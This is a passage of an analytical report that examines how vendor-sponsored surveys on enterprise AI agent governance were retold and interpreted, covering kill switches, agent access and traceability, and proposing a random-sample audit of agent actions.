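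Other retellings are wrong. Dataiku found that 68% of data executives believed their leaders overestimated AI's accuracy. Dayanand, in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, misreported this as leaders overestimating accuracy "by 68%". Kiteworks writes that 5% of 1Password's respondents thought the agent should be accountable, but Atwell gives 5% as the share who said the agent is accountable in practice.

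A change in who answered is at least as likely as a real decline in controls to explain the worse figures in Kiteworks' 2026 survey. Kiteworks' earlier report, *Data Security & Compliance Risk*, surveyed 225 leaders and found that 63% of organisations did not limit agents to authorised purposes and 60% had no kill switch to shut an agent off. In the 2026 survey of 459 people, the figures were 74% and 79%. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) concludes that the gap "widened", but it is hard to see why so many companies would have removed their kill switches.

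Some findings appear in surveys by several sponsors, while others depend on one.

| Finding | Sponsors that found it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies struggle to reconstruct what agents did | Dataiku, Arkose Labs, Aembit, Strata Identity, Kiteworks | The largest figures depend on strict wording |
| Agents often have too much access | Aembit, 1Password, Kiteworks | All three sell access controls |
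| People disagree about who answers for agents | Aembit, 1Password, Asana | Companies may differ while each has a clear owner |
| Executives think AI policies are clearer or better known than workers do | Okta, 1Password | The two groups may work for different companies |
| Workers lack skills or training | Deloitte, Asana, BCG | Most questions were not about protecting data |
| Human validation nearly tripled in a year | KPMG | Many more companies now have agents |
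| Agents reach about twice the types of data approved | 1Password | Nobody checked the answers against logs |
| Controls on agents are getting worse | Kiteworks | The samples differed |

The finding that agents are hard to trace has the broadest support, because the survey sponsors sell different products and asked different questions. It is also consistent with the undetected incidents in India. The exact percentage is much less certain than the existence of the problem.

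None of the sponsors tested whether the answers were true. Kiteworks (2026) calls its results "measured" because it builds its scores from yes-or-no answers about 11 security controls and 19 AI controls. These questions are less vague than asking respondents how confident they feel, but a respondent can still say yes to a kill switch that nobody has ever tried. Atwell found that half of the people who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure" also reported gaps in their view of which agents were using credentials.

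An auditor could measure a company's accountability directly by choosing 50 recent agent actions at random and giving the company one working day to name each agent's owner and produce the record of each action. The share of actions it could account for would be better evidence than its executives' confidence, and the auditor could repeat the test a year later to check for improvement.
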